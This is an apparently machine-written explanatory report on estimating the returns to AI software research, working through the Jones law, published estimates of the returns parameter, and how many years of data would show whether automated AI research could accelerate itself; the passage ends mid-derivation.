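# How many more years of data would pin down the returns to AI software research?

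## What is the returns parameter, and what would count as pinning it down?

Economists of innovation use the returns parameter, usually written r, to relate research effort to technical progress. For AI software, r is how many times efficiency doubles when research effort on the software doubles once. Software here means everything in an AI system apart from the chips: training methods, network designs, the choice of data, and the code around the finished model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines software efficiency as the inverse of the training compute (the amount of calculation) that a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. By its figures, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This means efficiency rose by a factor of about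 2.5 a year.

People have supplied most of the research effort behind such gains, but their share is shrinking. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, estimates that AI systems completed 1 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If AI systems came to do all of the work, better software would amount to a larger or more capable research staff, which would improve the software again. r matters because it determines whether each improvement would then bring the next one sooner.

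A toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows how software progress could either fade or speed up. A fixed stock of chips initially runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the six, four researchers need four and a half months for the 18, and progress fades. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second doubling takes a month and a half. Every doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress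 fades if the number of papers needed more than doubles each time and speeds up if it less than doubles.

### The Jones law

The economist Charles Jones published the standard equation for this tug-of-war in 1995, with whole economies in mind. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

where A is software efficiency and I is research input: researchers, compute for experiments and, increasingly, AI labour.

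The parallel-effort exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when more research is done at the same time. With λ = 1, doubling the input doubles the rate of progress. With λ = 0.6, doubling the input multiplies the rate by only about 1.5, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) calls this effect "stepping on toes". The difficulty exponent β determines how quickly the easy ideas run out, which Ord calls "fishing out". Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β) if input stays the same. The constant θ sets the general productivity of research, and so the overall speed of progress, but doesn't affect whether progress accelerates.

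Computer chips show the two exponents having opposite effects. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) calculate that doubling chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The growth rate held steady only because I rose fast enough to offset A's negative effect on growth.

That kind of steady state, in which A and I both grow at constant rates, goes by the name of balanced growth, and it yields a simple formula for r. Write g_A and g_I for the two growth rates. If g_A is constant, the right-hand side of the Jones law must be constant too, so the rise in I^λ exactly cancels the fall in A^(−β). Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives λ·g_I = β·g_A, and therefore

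r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

Suppose research input doubles every year while efficiency triples. The continuous growth rates are then g_I = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 for input and g_A = ln 3 ≈ 1.099 for efficiency. The ratio g_A/g_I is about 1.58, so efficiency doubles 1.58 times for each doubling of input. Forethought defines r using cumulative research effort instead of current effort, but on a balanced growth path both grow at the same rate, so the ratio is the same.

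The formula gives λ/β without separate estimates of λ and β, but it holds only on the balanced path, where the growth rate of A is constant. Off that path, the ratio g_A/g_I is below λ/β when progress is speeding up and above it when progress is slowing down. Erdil and colleagues warn that the ratio can mislead when λ is small. The reason follows from the Jones law (own calculation). After a change in the growth of input, a small gap between g_A and its new steady value closes at the rate λ·g_I. If input doubles yearly, half of the gap is gone after 1/λ years, which is 1.7 years if λ is 0.6 but five years if λ is 0.2. Five years is a long time in a field whose inputs have grown as unevenly as those of AI.

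### Why the line falls at 1

Now let AI do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If research input is proportional to software efficiency, I = kA for some constant k, and the Jones law becomes

growth rate of A = θ · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ exceeds β, so that r is above 1, because the growth rate then rises as A rises. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, and progress fades but never stops. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The toy model fits this scheme with λ = 1. Its fading case has β = 1.58 and r = 0.63, and its accelerating case has β = 0.58 and r = 1.71.

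Read literally, the equation sends A to infinity in finite time whenever r is above 1. Hardly anyone in the field expects that. Forethought points out that r must drop to zero as software nears its physical limits, and Ord shows that the infinity depends on the choice of a power law. Other equations give growth faster than any exponential with no such blow-up, and a real blow-up would need the time for one trip round the feedback loop to shrink towards zero. So r above 1 is best read as a claim about acceleration from wherever the software stands, for as long as r stays there. (Ord also uses the letter r for something else, the exponent 1 + λ − β. It passes 1 at the same point as λ/β but differs from it elsewhere.)

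The step from the Jones law to the threshold rests on several assumptions, the weakest of which is the proportionality I = kA. It holds almost by arithmetic if A measures how efficiently a finished model runs, since doubling A then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, and doubling that gives a developer a better model rather than twice as many copies. Chan and colleagues therefore have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

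Cunningham and colleagues replace the assumption with two further quantities: how strongly AI capabilities respond to software efficiency, and how strongly research effort responds to those capabilities. Progress accelerates only if the product of r and these two quantities exceeds 1. For example, if a doubling of A added only 0.7 doublings of effective research effort, r would have to exceed 1.43 (own arithmetic). On their account, full automation therefore doesn't guarantee acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) goes further and objects to treating greater ability as equivalent to more researchers, since that implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT papers. In its own model, efficiency gains act like population growth among automated researchers, while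 capability gains widen the set of research tasks that AI can do.

The threshold also requires AI to do all the research, with no human task left to slow it down. It leaves out compute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) treats this compute as a second input that may slow progress, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) scales r down to account for it. The threshold also takes λ and β from a period of human research and applies them to a much faster one. Chan and colleagues note that economists have historically checked such models against growth of a few per cent a year.

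These objections do more to change the threshold for r than to remove the need to measure it. Cunningham and colleagues still include r as a factor and estimate it from g_A/g_I. In *Efficiency vs Capability*, each condition for an explosion also depends on the growth rate of something observable divided by the growth rate of research inputs. A good estimate of r would not settle whether AI progress would feed on itself, but it is hard to see how anyone could settle that without one. The comparisons below use the standard threshold of 1. If the true threshold is 1.4, distinguishing r from it takes the same precision as distinguishing r from 1 at the same distance.

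### How precise is precise enough?

Any estimate of r comes from one stretch of history and is affected by luck, such as a breakthrough arriving in March instead of the following year, or a benchmark score coming out a little high. If the same years could be rerun many times with the same true r but fresh luck, the estimates would scatter around the true value, normally in a bell curve. The standard error measures the width of that scatter. About two thirds of the estimates would fall within one standard error of the true value, and 95 per cent within 1.96. The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, and would contain the true value in 95 reruns out of 100. Neither the standard error nor the interval accounts for mistakes that would recur in every rerun, such as counting the wrong people as researchers.

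The chess program Stockfish is a real case with unusually detailed records of both effort and progress. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives it a central estimate of r = 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.54 to 1.12. The central estimate is below 1, which implies that progress fades, but the interval also includes values above 1, which imply that it accelerates.

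The power of a study is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size if the difference is real. The usual test, two-sided at the 5 per cent level, rejects r = 1 when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 1 in either direction. If r really were 1, this would happen by luck one time in 20. If the true r were exactly 1.96 standard errors above 1, the estimates would scatter evenly around the cut-off, and half of all studies would miss the difference. Study design conventionally aims for 80 per cent power. That requires the true value to be 0.84 standard errors further out, because 80 per cent of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The difference must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, so the standard error can be at most the difference divided by 2.80.

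Three targets follow (own calculation, assuming bell-shaped errors and no systematic error).

| Target | Arithmetic | Standard error needed |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Telling a true r of 1.5 from 1 | 0.5 ÷ 2.80 | about 0.18 |
| (b) Telling a true r of 1.2 from 1 | 0.2 ÷ 2.80 | about 0.07 |
| (c) Knowing r within 10 per cent | 0.1 × r ÷ 1.96 | about 0.05 × r |

The values 1.5 and 1.2 are in line with the central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite for three subfields of AI research. Target (c) is a 95 per cent interval that extends no more than a tenth of r on either side of the estimate, regardless of the threshold. It is for anyone who wants to forecast how fast progress would accelerate or fade, and it requires a standard error of 0.06 if r is 1.2 and 0.08 if r is 1.5.

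The gap between (a) and (b) is wider than it looks. A study with data as good as the chess records (standard error 0.15) would distinguish a true r of 1.5 from 1 more than 90 per cent of the time. It would distinguish a true r of 1.2 from 1 only about 27 per cent of the time, and a study that only just met target (a) would do so about 20 per cent of the time. A null result from the latter study would be very weak evidence that r is 1 rather than 1.2.

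If the true r were exactly 1, this test could never settle the question. However long the series grew, the test would wrongly reject r = 1 one time in 20 and give no verdict the rest of the time. The interval would narrow around 1 but would usually still include values on both sides. When r is close to 1, the outcomes on either side look alike for a long time, so this limitation matters less than it otherwise would. For example, if β = 0.4 and r = 1.5, the time efficiency takes to double falls by half after five doublings, a 32-fold gain (own calculation). With r = 1.1, the same fall takes 25 doublings, by which point efficiency would have grown more than 30 million-fold.

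## How well is the parameter known now?

No published estimate of r for AI research has a standard error as small as 0.18, the loosest of the three targets, but one estimate for the chess program Stockfish does. The Stockfish estimate is more precise because there are hundreds of dated measurements of the program's efficiency, whereas each branch of AI has a single average growth rate, and the leading AI companies have a few years of staff counts and spending figures.

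### Chess, with 255 observations

The Stockfish project publishes Elo ratings, the measure of strength used in competitive chess, for successive versions of its program. Erdil and colleagues collected 255 of these ratings from 2013 to 2024 and converted them into efficiency, counting about 99 points as a doubling. They measured research input by the number of tests contributors completed each day on Fishtest, the project's network for testing changes to the program.

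They then fitted a version of the Jones law with random shocks. The model allows for rare large jumps because Stockfish's efficiency leapt in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network for judging positions. The observed history is most probable when λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476, which gives r = 0.825. They estimated the standard errors by refitting the model to 100 artificial versions of the record and measuring the scatter, which was 0.079 for λ, 0.066 for β and 0.15 for r. If the errors in λ and β were unrelated, the error in r would be about 0.20 (own calculation). It is smaller because a fit that overestimates λ tends to overestimate β too, and the two errors partly cancel in their ratio, r.

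Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and input by 23 per cent. Dividing these rates gives a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The slow approach to balanced growth can account for the difference. With λ at 0.392 and input growing at 23 per cent, a small gap between efficiency growth and its steady value takes nearly eight years to halve (own calculation). The fitted law puts that steady value at only about 19 per cent a year. Stockfish's efficiency growth was therefore slowing from a fast start for most of the period, and the ratio of 2.4 largely reflects that start.

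The fitted value has weaknesses. Erdil and colleagues could reject the hypothesis that testing effort had no effect on progress (p = 0.004), a test that the researcher series for US productivity fails. But when they fitted the model to the first 80 per cent of the data and predicted the rest, including testing effort made the remaining data only about 16 times as probable as leaving it out, which is modest support from a record this long. Contributors may also run more tests when improvements come easily, so that progress drives effort as well as resulting from it, and the study could not correct for this. The r of a program for one fixed game also may not carry over to AI research.

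### AI fields, with one growth rate each

For computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, Erdil and colleagues had one figure from earlier work, an average efficiency doubling time of nine months between 2012 and 2022. For reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, the doubling time was 11 months between 2015 and 2019. They treated two older kinds of software the same way: SAT solvers, which look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, and linear programming, which finds the best plan under linear constraints. The input in each case was the number of authors with papers on the subject in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work.

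A single growth rate cannot determine the three parameters of the Jones law, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference. This method starts from a prior, which assigns probabilities to the parameters' possible values before anyone looks at the data, and then gives more weight to the values that predicted the observation well. Their priors for λ and β each had a median of 1 and a long tail of large values. Together, these priors gave r a 90 per cent chance of lying between 0.027 and 37.5, a range of about three orders of magnitude. After one observation per field, the ranges were far narrower.

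| Field | Period | Doublings of efficiency (own calculation) | Growth ratio | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 13.3 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 10.5 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 4.4 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 3.2 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

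Computer vision illustrates why one number can remove so much of the prior. The growth ratio implies that the number of authors in the field rose by roughly 90 per cent a year. On a balanced growth path, efficiency would then have grown nearly 600-fold a year if r were 10, and about 3 per cent a year if r were 0.05 (own calculation). Efficiency in fact grew about 2.5-fold a year, so values of r near either end of the prior lost almost all their weight.

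That argument works only if the field was near its balanced path, and one growth rate isn't enough to tell whether it was. A field with a low r can still grow quickly for years if it starts well above the path, as Stockfish seems to have done. To deal with this, Erdil and colleagues scaled the prior so that a typical field would begin with efficiency growing at r times the growth rate of input, which makes steady growth of both the typical outcome under the prior. Under that assumption, the ratio of efficiency growth to input growth is close to r, and the median estimates of r for the two AI fields are close to that ratio.

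The data thus determine the centre of each estimate, while the prior and the model determine much of its width and supply the assumption that the growth ratio is a good guide at all. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that the scaling has a considerable effect. With a single data point, the method tends to attribute unexpectedly slow progress partly to diminishing returns, which lowers r. They also warn that nobody can test how well a model fits with only one observation, and that the intervals therefore understate the real uncertainty. Chess gives an idea of how large the hidden error could be. If Stockfish's records had contained only its average growth, the same method would probably have put r near 2.4 or somewhat lower, and nothing in the data would have revealed the problem.

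The estimates for both AI fields still lean towards acceleration, with between 75 and 95 per cent of the probability above 1 in each. The table also suggests that the value of waiting depends more on how many efficiency doublings occur than on how many years pass. The intervals narrow relative to their medians as the number of doublings rises, while linear programming, with 20 years of history, has the widest interval relative to its median. Four cases are few, but this pattern is expected because the unknown starting point matters less after many doublings.

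### Language models and the companies that build them

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill applied the same Bayesian method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as the input. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. Chan and colleagues list the three 90 per cent intervals, which round to 0.73–2.09, 0.38–2.71 and 1.07–3.21. The last must be for language models, since Ho and Whitfill say the language-model interval lies above 1.

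This is the best statistical evidence so far that r exceeds 1 in the field that matters most, but it is marginal. If the logarithm of r is normally distributed, the corresponding 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.96 to 3.57, which includes 1 (own calculation). The estimate also depends on the same kind of prior and on a single growth rate.

Comparing the two studies suggests that the method is sensitive to details. If Chan and colleagues list the intervals in the same order as Ho and Whitfill discuss the fields, the interval for computer vision moved from 0.82–2.42 to 0.73–2.09, and that for reinforcement learning from 0.46–3.67 to 0.38–2.71. The end points fell by between 11 and 26 per cent although the method was the same, and each fall is larger than the 10 per cent margin for r in target (c).

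Paper counts say little about research inside companies, so Ho and Whitfill also built an input measure from OpenAI's figures for 2022 to 2025. In natural-log units, its compute spending grew by 1.3 a year and its staff by 0.85, or about 3.7-fold and 2.3-fold. To combine the two, they weighted each by its share of research spending, which is the right weight if the company buys its inputs in competitive markets. OpenAI's 2024 budget had 1 billion dollars for research compute and 700 million for salaries, a compute share of 59 per cent. A more careful count gave about 75 per cent, and Ho and Whitfill used the average, 0.67. With efficiency growing by 1.1 a year, or threefold, the growth ratio is

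r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This figure is my own arithmetic and has no interval. It is not very sensitive to the compute weight, since a weight of 0.59 gives 0.99 and a weight of 0.75 gives 0.93. It assumes that efficiency grew at a constant rate, and Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for that quite weak.

The newest estimate, by Cunningham and colleagues in September 2026, is r = 1. They take staff, experimental compute and software efficiency all to be tripling each year, so r is ln 3 ÷ ln 3. The weights on staff and compute don't affect the result because both inputs grow at the same rate. This is also a rough point value without an interval.

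The calculations that give 0.96 and 1 both assume threefold growth in efficiency and draw on staff numbers at the same small group of companies, so they are not independent findings. Estimates of efficiency growth differ a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that include 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models and 10-fold a year for AI development as a whole. Combined with Ho and Whitfill's input growth, the first gives an r of 0.80 and the second an r of 2.0 (own calculation), so the choice of efficiency series alone can put r above or below 1.

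Estimates of research input are also becoming less certain. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the compute that companies spend on running AI systems as researchers, because nobody outside the companies knows its share of spending. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Including this compute would raise input growth and lower the ratio. Cunningham and colleagues justify the omission partly by noting that their figure for efficiency growth dates from 2024, before the surge.

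Even if we knew r precisely, we would not know how fast any acceleration would be, because that depends on λ and β separately. In computer vision, Erdil and colleagues' 90 per cent interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0, so the data barely constrain it. Chan and colleagues need values for both exponents, so they average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which Ho and Whitfill regard as unrealistic. With the same r and a λ of 0.6, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years (own calculation, using Chan and colleagues' initial doubling time of 4.5 months).

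### A range set by judgement

In Forethought's paper on the speed and size of a software intelligence explosion, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of r, which gives r about a 60 per cent chance of exceeding 1. They set the bounds by judgement, at a third of the median and three times the median, so the range is not a confidence interval.

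Davidson and Houlden's parameter also differs from the r in the other studies. They hold compute for experiments fixed and let only cognitive labour, human or artificial, grow. Their parameter is therefore αλ/β, where α is the weight of labour in research. They also define a doubling of software more broadly, as any improvement worth as much to AI research as running twice as many copies of the AI. Their central values of α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25 give 1.2 for αλ/β, but 2.4 for λ/β, which is what r means in the other studies (own arithmetic).

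They reach the median by adjusting the computer-vision estimate, which they round to 1.4:

| Adjustment | Running value |
|---|---|
| Historical estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the initial training (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer gain access to larger computers (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
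| Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting point only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel. The upward steps multiply the estimate by almost 3, and the downward steps divide it by more than 3. Some of these corrections are based on evidence. The factor of 2 is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The factor of 9/16 comes from comparing two measurements of progress on the same image-recognition task, one of which holds the level of performance fixed. Still, moderately different values for two or three steps would move the median well away from 1.2, and more years of the historical series would improve only the first row.

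The correction for fixed compute can by itself determine whether the estimates exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill illustrate it with a labour weight of one third, whereas Davidson and Houlden use one half. With a weight of one third, all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates fall below 1. The language-model estimate drops from 1.9 to about 0.6, and the top of its interval is only 1.07 (own arithmetic). Using this weight is equivalent to raising the threshold for λ/β from 1 to 3.

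### The estimates against the targets

The table below divides each standard error by the largest one each target allows, so a value of 1 or less meets the target (own calculation). Where a study gives a 90 per cent interval, the standard error is the interval's width divided by 3.29, a rough conversion that assumes a bell curve. The computer-vision result, for example, has half its probability between 1.24 and 1.60, with longer tails than a bell curve.

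The chess estimate meets only target (a). The standard errors for the AI fields are 2.7 to 5.5 times too large to meet even that target. Cunningham and colleagues' figure and Ho and Whitfill's company-based figure cannot be scored because they lack intervals, which does not mean they are more exact than the others.

| Estimate | Central r | 90% interval | Standard error | Target (a): 1.5 from 1 | Target (b): 1.2 from 1 | Target (c): within 10% |
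|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Computer vision, Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 0.49 | 2.7 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 0.98 | 5.5 | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Language models, papers, Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 0.65 | 3.6 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Language models, OpenAI data, Ho and Whitfill | 0.96 | none | none | – | – | – |
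| Leading companies, Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | none | none | – | – | – |
| Labour only, Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 (full range, by judgement) | none | – | – | – |

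## How fast does the uncertainty shrink as years are added?

How fast the uncertainty shrinks depends on what happens after a lucky year. If a breakthrough permanently raises software efficiency and research continues from there at its usual pace, the uncertainty in r is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of years, so halving it takes four times as many years of data. If the breakthrough only uses up ideas that researchers would have found a little later, the uncertainty eventually falls much faster, and halving it takes only about 1.6 times as many years. Adding years does not reduce errors that point in the same direction every year.

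The formulas below are derived for this report unless a source is cited. They assume that r is constant, that the field is near its balanced growth path and that research input grows at a steady rate g_I. T is the length of the series in years. Growth rates are in natural-log units, so input that doubles every year has g_I = 0.69. Since r = g_A/g_I, any error in g_A is divided by g_I to give the error in r. With that g_I, an error of 0.07 in g_A becomes an error of about 0.1 in r.

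### Permanent luck

Suppose log A rises by g_A in an average year, and each year adds a random shock with standard deviation σ. Nothing later undoes the shock, so a year that ends 10 per cent ahead leaves every later year 10 per cent ahead. Statisticians call such a series a random walk with drift, the drift being the average rise g_A. Good and bad years partly cancel, so the sum of the shocks over T years has a standard deviation of σ√T, not σT. The natural estimate of g_A is the total rise in log A divided by T, which has a standard error of σ√T/T, or σ/√T. Dividing by g_I gives

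standard error of r = σ/(g_I·√T)

If σ is 0.2 (purely as an example) and input doubles every year, 20 years of data give a standard error of 0.06.

Monthly readings don't improve on this. Twenty years contain 240 monthly rises, but their sum is the last reading minus the first, because the readings in between cancel out. Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, derived the same result for share prices. The variance of the estimated return is σ² divided by the length of the period, however many observations the period contains. He concluded that an accurate estimate would take a very long history even if the expected return never changed. A different estimator wouldn't help either. Canjels and Watson (1994), in *Estimating Deterministic Trends in the Presence of Serially Correlated Errors*, show that when shocks are permanent, average growth is already the most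 precise estimator in long series.

Frequent readings do improve the estimate of σ. Merton calculates that daily returns give an estimate of the variance about 19 times as precise as yearly returns over the same period. With a few years of monthly data on AI efficiency, we could therefore estimate how long it will take to pin down r, well before we could pin down r itself. The monthly benchmark scores would have to be accurate, since errors in them would look like real volatility.

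The 255 ratings of Stockfish were valuable for a different reason. Testing effort and efficiency did not always rise together, so the ratings could show how progress responded to changes in effort, which average growth over the whole period cannot show.

### Luck in the measurements

Measurement noise behaves differently because errors don't carry over from one year to the next. If a benchmark happens to make this year's models look better than they are, that doesn't raise next year's reading. Suppose each yearly reading of log A differs from the true value by a random amount with standard deviation m, independently of the other years. The best estimate of g_A is then the slope of a straight line fitted to all the points.

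The slope's standard error is m divided by the square root of a sum: the squared distances of the dates from the middle of the series. A longer series adds readings, and it also places them further from the middle, where they have more leverage on the slope. For yearly readings the sum is about T³/12, so

standard error of r = m·√12/(g_I·T^1.5)

With m = 0.2 and input that doubles every year, 20 years of data give 0.01.

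Noise in the recorded level of research input has the same effect, multiplied by r. If the two series have noise of size m_A and m_I, the m in the formula becomes √(m_A² + r²·m_I²). Taking monthly readings, twelve a year, would cut the standard error by a factor of about 3.5 if their errors were independent. Independence is hard to achieve because a benchmark that suits one style of model, or a count of researchers that misses contractors, tends to err in the same direction for longer than a month.

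Real series contain both luck in the research itself and measurement noise, whose effect shrinks faster as years are added. According to the two formulas, research luck becomes the larger source of uncertainty once T exceeds 3.5·m/σ years, which is three and a half years if m and σ are equal.

### Luck that corrects itself

The Jones law gives a reason to doubt that shocks to efficiency are permanent. A lucky burst of progress raises efficiency (A), which makes further ideas harder to find, so growth then stays below normal until research input catches up.

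To see how fast this happens, let x be the gap between log A and its balanced path. With θ constant, the Jones law makes growth equal to g_A·e^(−βx) when efficiency is ahead by x. For a small gap, this is about g_A − β·g_A·x. The gap therefore closes at the rate β·g_A. On a balanced path this equals λ·g_I, the rate at which growth also settles after a change in input. Call it κ:

κ = λ·g_I

If λ is 0.6 and input doubles every year, κ is 0.42. A lucky lead fades because the path rises to the level efficiency has already reached; efficiency does not fall.

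A shock that fades at rate κ lasts about 1/κ years, so a shock of size σ adds about σ/κ in total to the yearly gaps. In a long series, this does as much damage as independent yearly measurement noise of size σ/κ. Putting σ/κ in place of m gives

standard error of r ≈ σ·√12/(κ·g_I·T^1.5)

Canjels and Watson prove the equivalent result for any straight-line trend whose errors die away. Their version replaces κ with 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of an error that remains at the next observation. With σ = 0.2, λ = 0.6 and input that doubles every year, 20 years of data give a standard error of about 0.03.

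The same fast convergence occurs with other pairs of series that grow together. Stock (1987), in *Asymptotic Properties of Least Squares Estimators of Cointegrating Vectors*, gives the example of US national income and federal tax receipts. Both grew sharply after the Second World War, but receipts stayed near 19 per cent of income for three decades. Under the Jones law with a constant θ, log A and r·log I are such a pair, because the difference between them keeps returning to the same level. With any other value in place of r, the difference would grow without limit, so the error would soon be visible in the data.

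Stock proves that the error in the coefficient linking two such series shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T in ordinary regressions. In the formula above, the error shrinks even faster, in proportion to 1/T^1.5, because research input has a strong trend. More widely spread data give a more precise estimate of the slope, and steadily growing input spreads out in proportion to T, whereas series that wander without a trend, like those in Stock's proof, spread out in proportion to √T.

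His result also matters for the chess estimate, which could be biased because good progress may attract more effort. In an ordinary regression, this feedback biases the estimate no matter how long the series is, but when two series are tied together, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

Self-correcting shocks don't help much in a short series. Their formula gives a smaller error than the one for permanent shocks only when T exceeds √12/κ, or about 3.5/κ. With the values above, that is a little over eight years, and the advantage becomes large only well beyond that point.

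In a shorter series, the error depends heavily on where the field started. If it started close to its balanced path, the error is close to that for permanent shocks. If it could have started anywhere, the formula for self-correcting shocks still holds and gives a larger error than permanent shocks would. This is because a field with a low r whose efficiency starts far below its path grows fast while it catches up, so it looks just like a field with a high r. For Stockfish, the fitted λ and the growth of testing effort give a κ of about 0.09, so 3.5/κ is roughly 38 years, but the record covers only 11. Over those 11 years, an unknown starting point makes the error in the growth ratio about 3.5 times as large as permanent shocks alone would. An error of that kind is consistent with the earlier finding that the ratio was almost three times the fitted r.

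### Which kind of luck does AI research have?

The fast rate depends on θ staying constant. Some lucky finds leave θ unchanged. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists easy gains that AI research has already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data. If a team makes such a find a year early, that gain is no longer available a year later, so the lead fades. But a new network design that makes a series of further improvements possible also makes all later research more productive. This raises θ, and nothing in the Jones law reverses the increase.

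Suppose log θ takes a random step of size s each year and never returns. On the balanced path,

log A = (log θ + λ·log I − log g_A)/β

so a step of s in log θ eventually moves log A by s/β, for good. The standard error of r then follows the formula for permanent shocks again, with s/β in place of σ. Self-correcting shocks may still occur alongside the drift, but in a long series the drift dominates. Erdil and colleagues hold θ constant in their models, including the one they fitted to Stockfish. If θ in fact drifts, their standard errors are probably too small.

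Telling which case holds takes a long run of data. Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, find that two families of standard tests are poor at distinguishing a series that returns to a trend from one that wanders. The Durbin–Watson statistic, which measures how closely each error resembles the one before, does better. Canjels and Watson also assume that most researchers cannot know in advance which kind of series they have. They warn that methods built for errors that fade quickly give confidence intervals that are much too narrow when the errors fade slowly. When they allowed for this in post-war growth rates of income per head in 128 countries, most of the intervals were wide, and the record for language models is far shorter than those post-war series.

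A further difficulty applies only to the Jones law. The speed of correction depends on λ, which is hard to estimate when growth is steady. If log A and log I both rise along straight lines, the data determine the ratio λ/β but say little about λ or β separately. Erdil and colleagues show that this problem is severe for US productivity, where the two series have a correlation of 0.974. For separating λ from β, 67 yearly observations are worth about three. So the smooth growth that makes r easiest to estimate also makes it hard to know how reliable the estimate is.

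The permanent-shock formula is the safer assumption for planning. *On Estimating the Expected Rate of Return in Diffusion Price Models* supports Merton's pessimism for his own model of prices but finds that analysts can estimate the drift efficiently in some other models. The uncertainty therefore doesn't always shrink at the slow rate, but anyone who claims the faster rate should have to justify it.

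Over a long series, fitting a straight line is a safer choice than using average growth. If shocks are permanent, the line needs only about 20 per cent more years to be as precise, since Canjels and Watson put its relative efficiency at 5/6. If shocks correct themselves, the error of average growth shrinks only in proportion to 1/T, while the line's error shrinks faster, so the line's advantage keeps growing as years are added.

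### Errors that stay

If the recorded growth of efficiency is too high by an amount b every year, the estimate of r is too high by b/g_I, whatever the value of T. With b = 0.1 and input that doubles every year, the estimate is 0.14 too high after 20 years and after 200. Adding years then does some harm, because it narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

Only errors in growth rates have this effect. A count that includes half of all researchers every year still gives the right growth rate and the right r, but one that omits a rising share of them does not. These errors are easy to make in AI. Chan and colleagues point out that training compute and software improved together, so gains attributed to software may have come from compute.

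The published estimates suggest that such errors are large. *Efficiency vs Capability* pools four measures of efficiency growth into a central value of 0.92 a year, with a range from 0.42 to 2.02. Dividing by the growth of research staff gives an r of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In its simulations, uncertainty about efficiency growth accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty over whether an intelligence explosion occurs, compared with 11 per cent for the growth of research input. Much of the range comes from differences between methods, because one measure tracks the efficiency of running finished models and the other three track the efficiency of training them. Ten more years of data would make each method's estimate steadier, but the gaps between the methods could remain.

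### From standard errors to years

A study with 80 per cent power needs a standard error no larger than |r − 1|/2.80. Setting the standard error for permanent shocks equal to this limit and solving for T gives the number of years needed:

T = (2.80·σ/(g_I·|r − 1|))²

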